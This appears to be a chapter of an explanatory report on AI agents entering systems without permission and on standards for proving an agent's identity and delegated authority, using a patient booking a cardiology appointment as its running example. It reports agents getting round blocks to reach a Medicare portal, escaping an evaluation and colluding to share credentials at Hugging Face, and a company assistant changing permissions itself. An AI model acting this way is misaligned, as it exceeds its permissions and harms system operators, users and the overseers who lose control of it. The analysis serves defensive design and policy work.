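Signing more of the request would not prevent the theft of the notes. If the proof covered the whole message to the mail provider, it would only confirm that the agent had entered the stranger's address. If the token gave access to only one ECG, the record service would refuse to release the notes, but the agent could still send the ECG to the wrong address.

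## Agents that enter systems without permission

In the Drift theft, the intruders used tokens that companies had legitimately granted to an application. An agent can also enter a system whose operator never gave it access. An attacker may have sent it, it may have got in on its own while working on an ordinary task, or its user may have sent it into her own account at a company that forbids agents. The operator may see much the same requests in all three cases, but different people are responsible and different safeguards apply.

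### An attack reported in Spain

In September 2026, the Spanish regulator AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach attributed to an AI agent. According to *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026), the agent logged in to an organisation's system, searched an application by itself until it found a flaw, then altered personal data and accessed invoices.

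This account comes from the organisation that suffered the breach. Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director, said the account needed further analysis before anyone drew conclusions. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) also describes the agent's actions as alleged. The AEPD could therefore confirm that it had received the notice, but not yet that an agent had done all this unaided. An organisation's logs mostly show requests, so attributing them to an agent rather than to a person using ordinary scripts takes some inference.

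Pérez Bes added that the use of a particular AI model doesn't mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider, or built the tool for crime. An attacker could have used an ordinary commercial product.

A single case is also weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. The AEPD received 4,494 breach notices in the twelve months to June 2026. Pérez Bes said this one notification did not establish a trend, but he took it as a sign that attacks using AI are no longer only a theoretical risk. Markovic provides some support for this, reporting that Google's threat researchers see attackers automating the search for weaknesses and the theft of credentials, with less human involvement than before.

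The Spanish case is unusual because data was altered. Of the notices the AEPD received in June 2026, 418 involved a loss of confidentiality and only 20 a loss of integrity, meaning that someone changed data without permission. For a patient like Maria, a changed record can be more dangerous than a copied one. An intruder who could edit a clinic's invoices might replace the clinic's bank account number and receive her deposit, though nobody has reported this happening in Spain.

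The AEPD expects agents to make known attacks faster and more adaptable, leaving defenders less time to respond. It recommends holding less data, limiting access, fixing flaws and supervising suppliers, which are mostly familiar measures.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, though nobody had told it to. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

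The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026 Canberra time (still 18 June in the United States), it entered another body's system, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

According to OpenAI's notice to the government, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

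A statement by Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, also supports OpenAI's finding about patients. According to the Cyprus Mail, he said that the portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. A later iTnews report, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, contradicts the finding about credentials. Credentials could matter more than the statistics if they give access to other systems, which is why the Drift thieves searched for them.

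OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after the internal record and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

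Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticised the delay. He also asked why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The government set up a task force and a rapid review, and the incident has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Albanese said the agent had met blocks and found a way around them. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers on several Australian government websites and "took actions we did not intend". These accounts are compatible. The agent apparently treated a refusal as a technical obstacle, when it should have treated it as a decision about what it was allowed to see.

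Consumer agents could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the health-record service won't release Maria's ECG because the access she has granted doesn't cover it. Her agent should tell her and let her decide whether to extend that access. An agent trained mainly to complete tasks might instead look for another way to get the file.

### Other research and test runs

Several similar incidents became public in 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed in July that an agent had escaped from a safety evaluation and breached its systems. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to the Cyprus Mail, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems.

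These incidents can't be used to estimate how often consumer agents enter systems without permission, because the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of a public product and Anthropic's models were taking part in security tests. Dividing incidents by OpenAI's "billions" of runs wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because many of those runs may have had no contact with outside websites and a review of old logs may miss incidents. The cases do show that an agent can enter a system without its developer or the system's operator intending it to.

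### When the customer agrees and the company objects

Suppose the cardiologist advises Maria to buy a blood-pressure monitor, and she asks her agent to order one from her Amazon account. Maria has given the agent permission, but Amazon doesn't want outside agents in its shop. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about this conflict.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the assistant shops:

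1. The browser, which runs on the customer's own computer, loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with an instruction, such as which item to select.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser.

Perplexity therefore receives images of whatever the customer's account displays. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Perplexity told the court that it encrypts these images in transit and deletes them within 30 days, and that the assistant cannot log in to an account by itself.

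Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use its shop. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant's requests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and its complaint, filed in November, alleges that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

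The suit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against hacking, which prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the appeals court that later heard Amazon's case held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents.

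Amazon argued that Perplexity is responsible for its assistant's access to customers' password-protected accounts because Perplexity's servers direct the assistant inside them. In its October 2025 letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon added that it can't manage the risks of an agent that conceals its presence.

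Perplexity replied that none of its computers enters Amazon's systems. An expert for Amazon had conceded that Perplexity's servers send Amazon no direct requests. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, and argued that any intention to enter an account belongs to the customer who gives the instruction. In its appeal, Perplexity also warned that Amazon's reading of a criminal law would let platforms use it to block competing technology that their users had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

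Both companies also have money at stake. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. But Amazon's commercial interest doesn't refute its security argument. A company can hardly investigate a suspicious order if it doesn't know that an agent placed it.

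### What the courts have decided

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's shop. She called the question close but found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation. Perplexity had argued that a ban would make it lose its head start in AI shopping, but Chesney answered that people could still use Comet on other websites, according to Courthouse News. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon suspended her order, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports.

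On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. It reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon's servers, because only the customer's browser communicates with them. The assistant can't be the one accessing them because the law concerns access by a person, and the court considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, identifies this as the main difference from *Power Ventures*. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

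The court also considered that customers who used the assistant might have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity if the company had broken the law by entering Amazon's systems. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so judges resolve its ambiguities against liability.

This ruling does not establish that Maria's consent is enough. Once the court had decided who accessed Amazon's computers, it did not need to decide whether the access was authorised. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as the one with access. The court also did not rule on other kinds of claim, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

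The result therefore depends heavily on where the agent runs. Comet loads Amazon's pages on the customer's computer, but an agent that logs in from its developer's servers connects to Amazon directly. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor advise developers to avoid such connections. Avoiding them may reduce developers' legal risk, but it does little to protect Maria's privacy, because Comet still sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers.

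Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

### From hacking law to contract law

Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse and that Meta had declined.

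Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would use its shop, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent never sees users' passwords, but that doesn't resolve the objection about storage, since Meta still keeps a copy.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports a right to refuse agents, but it doesn't settle how far that right extends into a customer's own account. Maria can let her sister order the monitor while they sit at the same computer. Amazon would reply that her sister doesn't send pictures of the account to another company or place orders for thousands of people.

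The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The complaint now relied more on contract law than on hacking law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

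Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The decision doesn't establish that those claims are true. If the assistant works differently on those devices, and Perplexity's servers connect to Amazon directly, the reasoning in the August ruling may not protect the company against these claims.

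A contract claim could also reach customers, because they accepted Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees a difficult trade-off. If every website could enforce a ban on agents, people would have to check each site's terms or risk breaking them by accident. But websites also need the power to exclude hostile software, and Amazon had made its wishes clear.

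In practice, a company can refuse an agent only if it recognises the agent. If agents signed their requests, companies could recognise them more easily and could admit some while blocking others.

### Who must tell whom about a breach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duty to report a breach on the data's controller, such as Maria's clinic, regardless of who caused it. Under Article 33, the controller must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must notify the controller it works for. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

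If a criminal's agent altered Maria's records at an EU clinic, the clinic would have to notify the regulator and probably Maria. She would not always hear about a less serious breach. In December 2025, organisations told the AEPD in 45 notices that they would not inform the people affected. Some of these decisions may have been lawful, because the duty to inform people depends on the level of risk.

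These rules work poorly when the agent's developer knows about the breach and the victim doesn't. In the Medicare case, Services Australia couldn't report or repair anything until it read OpenAI's email. Under the GDPR, a developer whose agent enters someone else's system is normally neither a controller of the victim's data nor a processor acting for the victim. The developer might become a controller of any personal data its agent brought back, but Article 33 still wouldn't clearly require it to warn the victim. If the agent reached only program files and statistics, there would be no personal data breach to notify. A separate duty on developers to report such intrusions promptly to the system's operator would close this gap.

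Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the Cyprus Mail that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. But such laws often depend on what a person knew or intended, and the law firm Shumaker notes that courts may have to decide whose knowledge and intention count when an agent acts.

The customer in the Amazon case chose to visit Amazon, but the person who asked OpenAI's agent about medical spending may never have thought of the Medicare portal. If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, a court applying a law like the CFAA might find that nobody intended the unauthorised access. It could still consider whether the developer was negligent in letting the agent run without adequate limits, a tort question that the Ninth Circuit expressly left open.

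## Proving which agent is acting and for whom

Amazon had trouble recognising the agents it wanted to keep out. Maria's cardiology clinic would like to take bookings from agents, but only from those acting for its patients. It receives an appointment request, signed as Maria's assistant, that gives her date of birth and phone number, but anyone who had seen her referral letter could have sent it.

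On 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing public infrastructure lets a government service check such a message. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that she considered national ID systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action. She rated the means of establishing whom an agent acts for as partial, and the means of confirming that a specific action falls within its authority as still "to be built". A private clinic is probably worse placed than a government office, since it may have no link to a national ID system.

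### Four meanings of an agent's identity

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that the question "which agent is this?" can refer to, because checking one proves little about the others.

| Identity | What it refers to | What the clinic could verify today |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model | Almost nothing, because the model runs on someone else's servers |
| Configured agent | The model together with its instructions, tools and settings | The name and company on a signed agent card, but not the instructions the agent is following |
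| Running process | One program running on one machine at this moment | A certificate, if the clinic trusts whoever issued it |
| Delegated authority | What a particular user has allowed the agent to do | A token, if the clinic trusts the server that issued it |

A developer can compute a hash of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to identify the file exactly. But a clinic dealing with an agent receives only messages, and it can't tell from them which file produced the text. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a card doesn't prove that the described model is the one running.

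The configured agent is even harder to identify, because its instructions, tools and credentials can all change while the model stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses there. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to signatures of its current code and model, and checking both whenever the agent performs a critical operation. An altered agent would fail the check. An employer could do this for its own agents, but the clinic would first have to learn which signatures to expect from every assistant on the market. Even then, the check would miss text planted in an email, because such text changes neither the code nor the model.

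For a booking, the clinic needs a company it can hold responsible and evidence that Maria wanted the appointment. It hardly needs to know which model wrote the message. Usable standards exist for both needs, but they come from different sources and nobody designed them for a patient's personal assistant.

### SPIFFE certificates for running processes

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving a running program a short-lived certificate instead of a stored password. It suits large companies, where thousands of programs start and stop every day. SPIRE, a widely used implementation, works roughly like this:

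1. An administrator registers a name for the program, made up of the company's own domain and the program's role, and describes the program that may use it.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. When the program starts, it asks the helper for an identity. The helper doesn't ask for a password. It asks the operating system which user account, file or container the request came from.
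4. If the answers match the registration, the program gets a certificate with its name and a matching private key. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

When two programs connect, each shows its certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. A thief who copies the certificate can't use it without the key. If he steals both, he can use them until the certificate expires, or longer if he still has access to the machine.

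Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature part of agent identity and the only part ready for production. They note that a certificate identifies the process on the connection but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. The certificate also doesn't identify Maria, because the assistant's company might run the same program for a million customers, whose requests would all carry certificates with the same name.

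The clinic would also have to trust the company's certificate server. SPIFFE lets two organisations exchange public keys so that each can check the other's certificates. A clinic might arrange this with its laboratory, but is unlikely to do so with every company whose assistant a new patient might use.

### Signed web requests

HTTP Message Signatures need less preparation. The IETF published this standard in February 2024 as RFC 9421. It lets the sender of a web request sign chosen parts of it. A further set of IETF drafts, called Web Bot Auth, applies the method to bots and agents, so that a website can recognise one it has never dealt with before. A request to the clinic would work as follows:

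1. The assistant's company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the company's software lists the parts it will sign, such as the clinic's domain and the requested page. It adds the time, an expiry time and a reference to the key.
3. It signs this list with the private key and sends the signature with the request, along with the location of the public key.
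4. The clinic's server gets the public key, rebuilds the list from the request that actually arrived, and checks the signature against it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the company's private key signed those parts of the request. Unlike DPoP, which ties an access token to a key, the method doesn't require a token. The signature can also cover a hash of the message body, so the clinic would notice if someone had changed Maria's phone number on the way.

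But the sender decides what to sign, and the Web Bot Auth drafts require little more than the destination's domain and the signature's period of validity. If the assistant signs only those, anyone who obtains the request could attach its signature to a different request to the same clinic until the signature expires. The encrypted connection makes interception difficult, and the clinic can prevent reuse by requiring a one-time value.

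Amazon could use such signatures to distinguish Muse from Meta's customers, which gives a developer a reason not to sign. Perplexity declined to identify its assistant's requests to Amazon. A website that wants to make agents sign has to reject unsigned automated traffic, and an agent in an ordinary browser can still try to pass for a person.

Signing requests is also technically difficult for agents that run on the user's own computer. If every copy of a browser such as Comet contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it, so the company would have to sign each request on its servers or give every copy its own key.

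Even a valid signature identifies only the company. If a stranger opens an account with the same assistant and types in Maria's name and date of birth, his request to the clinic carries the same valid signature as hers.

### A token that names Maria and the agent

OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, can show that the agent is acting for Maria. A program gives an authorisation server one token and gets back another for a particular purpose. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains that this lets an agent act for a user under its own identity, because the new token records both identities.

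Maria has no account with the clinic, so another organisation must vouch for her. Suppose the clinic accepts tokens from a regional health login that patients use at many practices. Suppose also that her assistant passes the appointment search to a sub-agent run by a specialist booking company.

1. Maria logs in to the health login and allows her assistant to read her referral and her ECG, search for appointments and book one. The assistant receives a token for this.
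2. The assistant asks the health login to exchange it for a narrower token that the sub-agent can use at the clinic. It sends its own token as evidence of Maria's permission and a credential that identifies the sub-agent.
3. The health login checks both, and checks its own rules on whether this sub-agent may act for Maria. It then issues the new token.
4. The sub-agent sends the new token to the clinic with the booking request.

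The assistant makes the exchange itself, so the sub-agent never holds the token that opens Maria's ECG. The new token would contain these entries:

| Entry | In this token | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Regional health login | Who issued and signed the token |
| sub | Patient 4821 | The user, Maria |
| aud | The cardiology clinic | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | Search for and book appointments | What the token permits |
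| exp | Ten minutes from now | When it expires |
| act | The booking sub-agent | Who is acting for Maria now |
| act, inside the first act | Maria's assistant | Who acted for her before |

The clinic checks the token's signature, audience, expiry time and scope, and can then record that the sub-agent made the booking for patient 4821. As with any bearer token, a thief could use a stolen copy unless the health login also binds the token to the sub-agent's key.

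RFC 8693 also permits a token without the "act" entry. The standard calls this impersonation, because the clinic would see only Maria. The entry can reveal an agent, but its absence doesn't show that a person is typing, because an agent that logs in with Maria's password also gets a token without it.

Not every agent needs a user's name in its token. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents that work for a business from those that do a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets from all customers should act under its own identity alone. The clinic's booking agent should too, because it handles every patient's requests. An agent doing a task for one person should carry both its own identity and that person's, and may do only what both are allowed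 to do.

### Authority that may only shrink

Thakker's rule can be written with sets. Let U be everything Maria may do at a service and A everything the service lets her assistant do. The permissions she grants, S₁, must lie within both:

S₁ ⊆ U ∩ A

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∩ picks out what two sets have in common. If the assistant passes permissions S₂ to the sub-agent, and the sub-agent passes S₃ to a further service, the same principle gives:

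S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁

In Maria's case, S₁ contains four permissions: read the referral, read the ECG, search and book. S₂ contains only search and book. If the sub-agent uses an outside calendar service to compare free times, S₃ should contain only search. If that service turns out to be malicious, it can see the clinic's free appointments but cannot book one or fetch the ECG.

A single authorisation server can easily prevent a new token from carrying more permissions than the old one by comparing the requested permissions with those in the old token and refusing any extras. But RFC 8693 leaves that decision to each server's policy, so a server can follow the standard and still issue a token with more permissions.

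The rule is much harder to enforce when several organisations are involved. Suppose the booking company runs its own authorisation server and issues the token for the calendar service. The calendar service then receives what the booking company wrote, and has no record of what Maria agreed to at the health login. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from a company that sells authorisation software, describes the same problem. When one agent calls another, which then calls a service, the service often receives the second agent's credential but not the limits the user originally set.

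The "act" entries don't fix this, because they list who acted but not what each party was allowed to do. A dishonest server could also leave a name off the list. RFC 8693 requires the receiving service to base its decision on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

The organisations may also use different names for permissions. The health login might call a permission "book appointment" while the booking company calls it "write to calendar", which could include cancelling other patients' appointments. A computer can test whether S₃ lies within S₂ only if both sets use the same terms. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth does not map its scopes to what an agent can actually do.

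Similarly, if Maria cancels her grant at the health login, a token the booking company has already issued may keep working until it expires, because nobody tells the booking company she cancelled.

Passing Maria's original token along the whole chain would let everyone see her limits, but it would also let each recipient use the token. Thakker warns that this turns every step into a place to steal the token, and MCP forbids its servers to pass tokens along in this way.

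Several groups are working on fixes. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that carries the details of an authorisation from one program to the next and narrows the authority as it is passed on. Its designers intend it mainly for programs within one trusted environment, such as a single company, so it wouldn't by itself carry authorisation from the assistant to the clinic. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, has proposed ways for an agent to act visibly on a user's behalf, with approval requests sent to the user's own device. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could answer such requests as fast as agents would send them. A threat-modelling group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) itself sees a gap between the detailed access decisions that people and agents expect and the systems that organisations have put in place.

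Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of delegations. To be safe today, a clinic could accept requests only from an agent that Maria authorised directly, and refuse any that come through sub-agents.

### Decentralised identifiers as an alternative

Eichholtzer describes three ways for a service to check a grant of authority. It can keep the record itself, ask an authoritative source, or accept signed evidence that the agent presents. Finland uses the second method in Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, which lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. Decentralised identifiers belong to the third method.

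A decentralised identifier, or DID, is an identifier that its holder can create without asking a central authority. It points to a short document containing the holder's public keys, and the holder proves control of the identifier by signing with the matching private key. The web standards body W3C has also standardised verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a person, organisation or program. Eichholtzer compares such a credential to a sealed letter of authority that a service can check even without an internet connection.

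For Maria's errand, the two could work together like this:

1. Her health insurer signs a credential with her name and date of birth and links it to a key in the wallet app on her phone.
2. Her wallet signs another credential, which allows her assistant to search for and book one cardiology appointment before Friday.
3. The assistant signs a narrower one for the sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent gives the clinic all three and proves that it holds its own key.

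The clinic can now check S₂ ⊆ S₁ without involving the health login or any other authorisation server, because it has both Maria's grant and the assistant's. This is the strongest argument for the approach, since the OAuth chain fails where the last service can't inspect the earlier steps.

The clinic still has to decide whose signatures to accept. Anyone can create a DID and sign a statement claiming to be Maria, so the clinic can rely on her credential only if it trusts the insurer that issued it. The organisations also need a common vocabulary for permissions, just as they do with OAuth. Checking a letter offline doesn't tell the clinic whether Maria has since withdrawn it, so the clinic must also consult an up-to-date list, which brings back some of the dependence on a central service.

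SpruceID builds software for such wallets and credentials, and its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) tells NIST that its designs can be adapted to agents. SpruceID also asks NIST to build a demonstration that compares them with OAuth delegation on scalability, security and operating effort. The company would profit from a good result, but the test would be useful because the argument so far rests mostly on how each design should work.

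Most specialists seem to prefer extending what exists. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference in 2026 that the field is divided between evolution and revolution, and that the larger camp favours evolution. The two approaches can be combined. For example, the health login in Maria's case could accept a credential from her wallet as proof of who she is and then issue ordinary OAuth tokens.

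### Where the standards stand

| Standard | What it can show the clinic | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which organisation's process is connecting | Ready for production, mainly inside companies |
| WIMSE | The same, across several systems | In development at the IETF; NIST called it emerging in August 2026 |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Who signed a web request | IETF standard since February 2024 |
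| Web Bot Auth | Which company's bot or agent sent the request | IETF drafts |
| OAuth Token Exchange | The user and the agent acting for her | IETF standard since January 2020 |
| Transaction Tokens | How authority passed from one program to the next | In development |
| Decentralised identifiers | Who controls a key | W3C standard since July 2022 |
| Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | What an issuer has stated about the holder | W3C standard since May 2025 |

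WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) builds on ideas from SPIFFE. Its working group has received a draft called AIMS, which combines existing standards into one design for agents and gives an agent's credential two identities. Otsuka and colleagues found AIMS more comprehensive than the alternatives, but the draft's security sections were still unfinished in April 2026.

Even after a standard is finished, the clinic can use it only if its booking software and the patient's assistant both support it. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities.

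### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

NIST began to address the problem in February 2026 with a draft concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. They also asked for comments on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how an organisation can keep a tamper-proof record of actions.

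The paper limited the project to agents within enterprises, where the organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. It excluded external agents from untrusted sources. To the clinic, Maria's assistant is an external agent of this kind.

NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most of them with dozens of pages of attachments, and decided early on to include consumer uses as well, according to Galluzzo. On 27 October it published ten principles for building agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they require:

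- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an investigator can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People take part in decisions when the stakes are high.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record that the agent can't alter preserves its actions and reveals any tampering.

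Separating permission from decision matters most when an agent encounters planted instructions. These may lead a language model to try to email Maria's psychiatric notes to a stranger, but ordinary code with fixed rules should determine whether the request goes through. NIST expects organisations to combine the tenets and apply them according to risk. To stop a confused deputy, for instance, an organisation needs visible delegation, minimal access, policy kept separate from the model, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

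The tenets describe goals and leave the choice of protocol open. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an effort it outlined in September concerns agents in software development, which is a long way from a patient booking an appointment. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as open for comments, which the centre now reviews on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.)

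In August, NIST pointed out that an employer can register its agents and issue their credentials, but a bank or clinic can't do this for the agents its customers bring. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents their own means of authentication, tied to the user's identity. NIST says this work is at an early stage.

The clinic can partly work around this gap without a new standard. If Maria's doctor sent the referral directly, the clinic has a phone number for her that didn't come from the agent. It could hold the appointment and text that number for confirmation before accepting the ECG or a deposit. This takes Maria a few seconds and would stop a stranger who knows only her name and date of birth, though not one who has her phone.

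### Verified agents can still do harm

A common objection to all these mechanisms is that they establish who is acting but do little to establish whether the action is right. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this, and a certificate would have identified it correctly throughout.

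An agent can also gain new abilities after an organisation has approved it, while the level of trust placed in it stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

Supporters of agent identity can fairly answer that it is meant to make other protections possible, not to judge an agent's actions. A clinic can't limit an agent to searching for appointments if it can't recognise the agent, and after a mistake it needs to know whom to ask. But even on this view, a verified identity is no reason to give an agent wide access.

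Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face-scanning technology, takes the objection further, arguing that if an agent can use Maria's passkey or password, a service can't tell whether she or the agent approved an action. His company has released open-source software that asks for proof an agent can't supply, such as a live face. iProov benefits if services adopt this view, but the weakness is real. A version of it appeared when ServiceNow's agent asked an impersonator to confirm his own order.

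### Criminals with valid keys

A criminal can register a domain for a few euros, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Other attackers can steal credentials. The research organisation METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had set up a way to communicate, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other.

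Signatures still help after the first offence, because the clinic can block the key or domain used in it. The criminal can register another, so a blocklist alone won't keep him out for long. Eichholtzer recommends that services accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones. That would make fraud considerably harder, since a new domain would start with no access. It would also give power to whoever runs the register. A large shop could leave out a competitor's agent and call it a security measure, and a small developer might wait months for admission.

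It seems reasonable for the clinic to let any signed agent see its available appointments, which carries little risk, and to ask for stronger evidence before booking one or accepting a file.

### Identifiers that reveal too much

If Maria's assistant shows the same identifier everywhere, the clinic, a pharmacy and a shoe shop can compare their records and find that one person visited all three. She might have avoided this by using a different email address for each. A key unique to her copy of a browser would identify her as reliably as a customer number.

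How much an identifier reveals about Maria depends largely on whom it describes. If a company uses one Web Bot Auth key for all its customers, the shoe shop can use it to identify Maria's assistant but not Maria herself. Tokens can also protect her, because OpenID Connect, a login standard based on OAuth, lets a server give each service a different number for the same person. Maria could be patient 4821 at the clinic and customer 977 at the pharmacy. Short-lived identities for individual agents have the same advantage, as long as the agent's company keeps a private record for tracing complaints.

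These measures don't hide Maria from the server that issues the tokens. In the example, the health login receives her request for a token for a cardiology clinic, and over the years its operator could compile a fairly complete list of her doctors. Credentials in a wallet avoid this because the clinic can check them without contacting the insurer, but in the chain described above they show the clinic every company that handled the errand.

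Separate numbers also give little protection where a service needs Maria's real name. The clinic has to know who its patient is, and it could match her with the pharmacy's records by name and date of birth, whatever number the token contains. Separate numbers help more when her agent is only comparing prices or looking up opening hours, though the agent may not need to identify her at all for those tasks.

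## Permission for a single payment or health record

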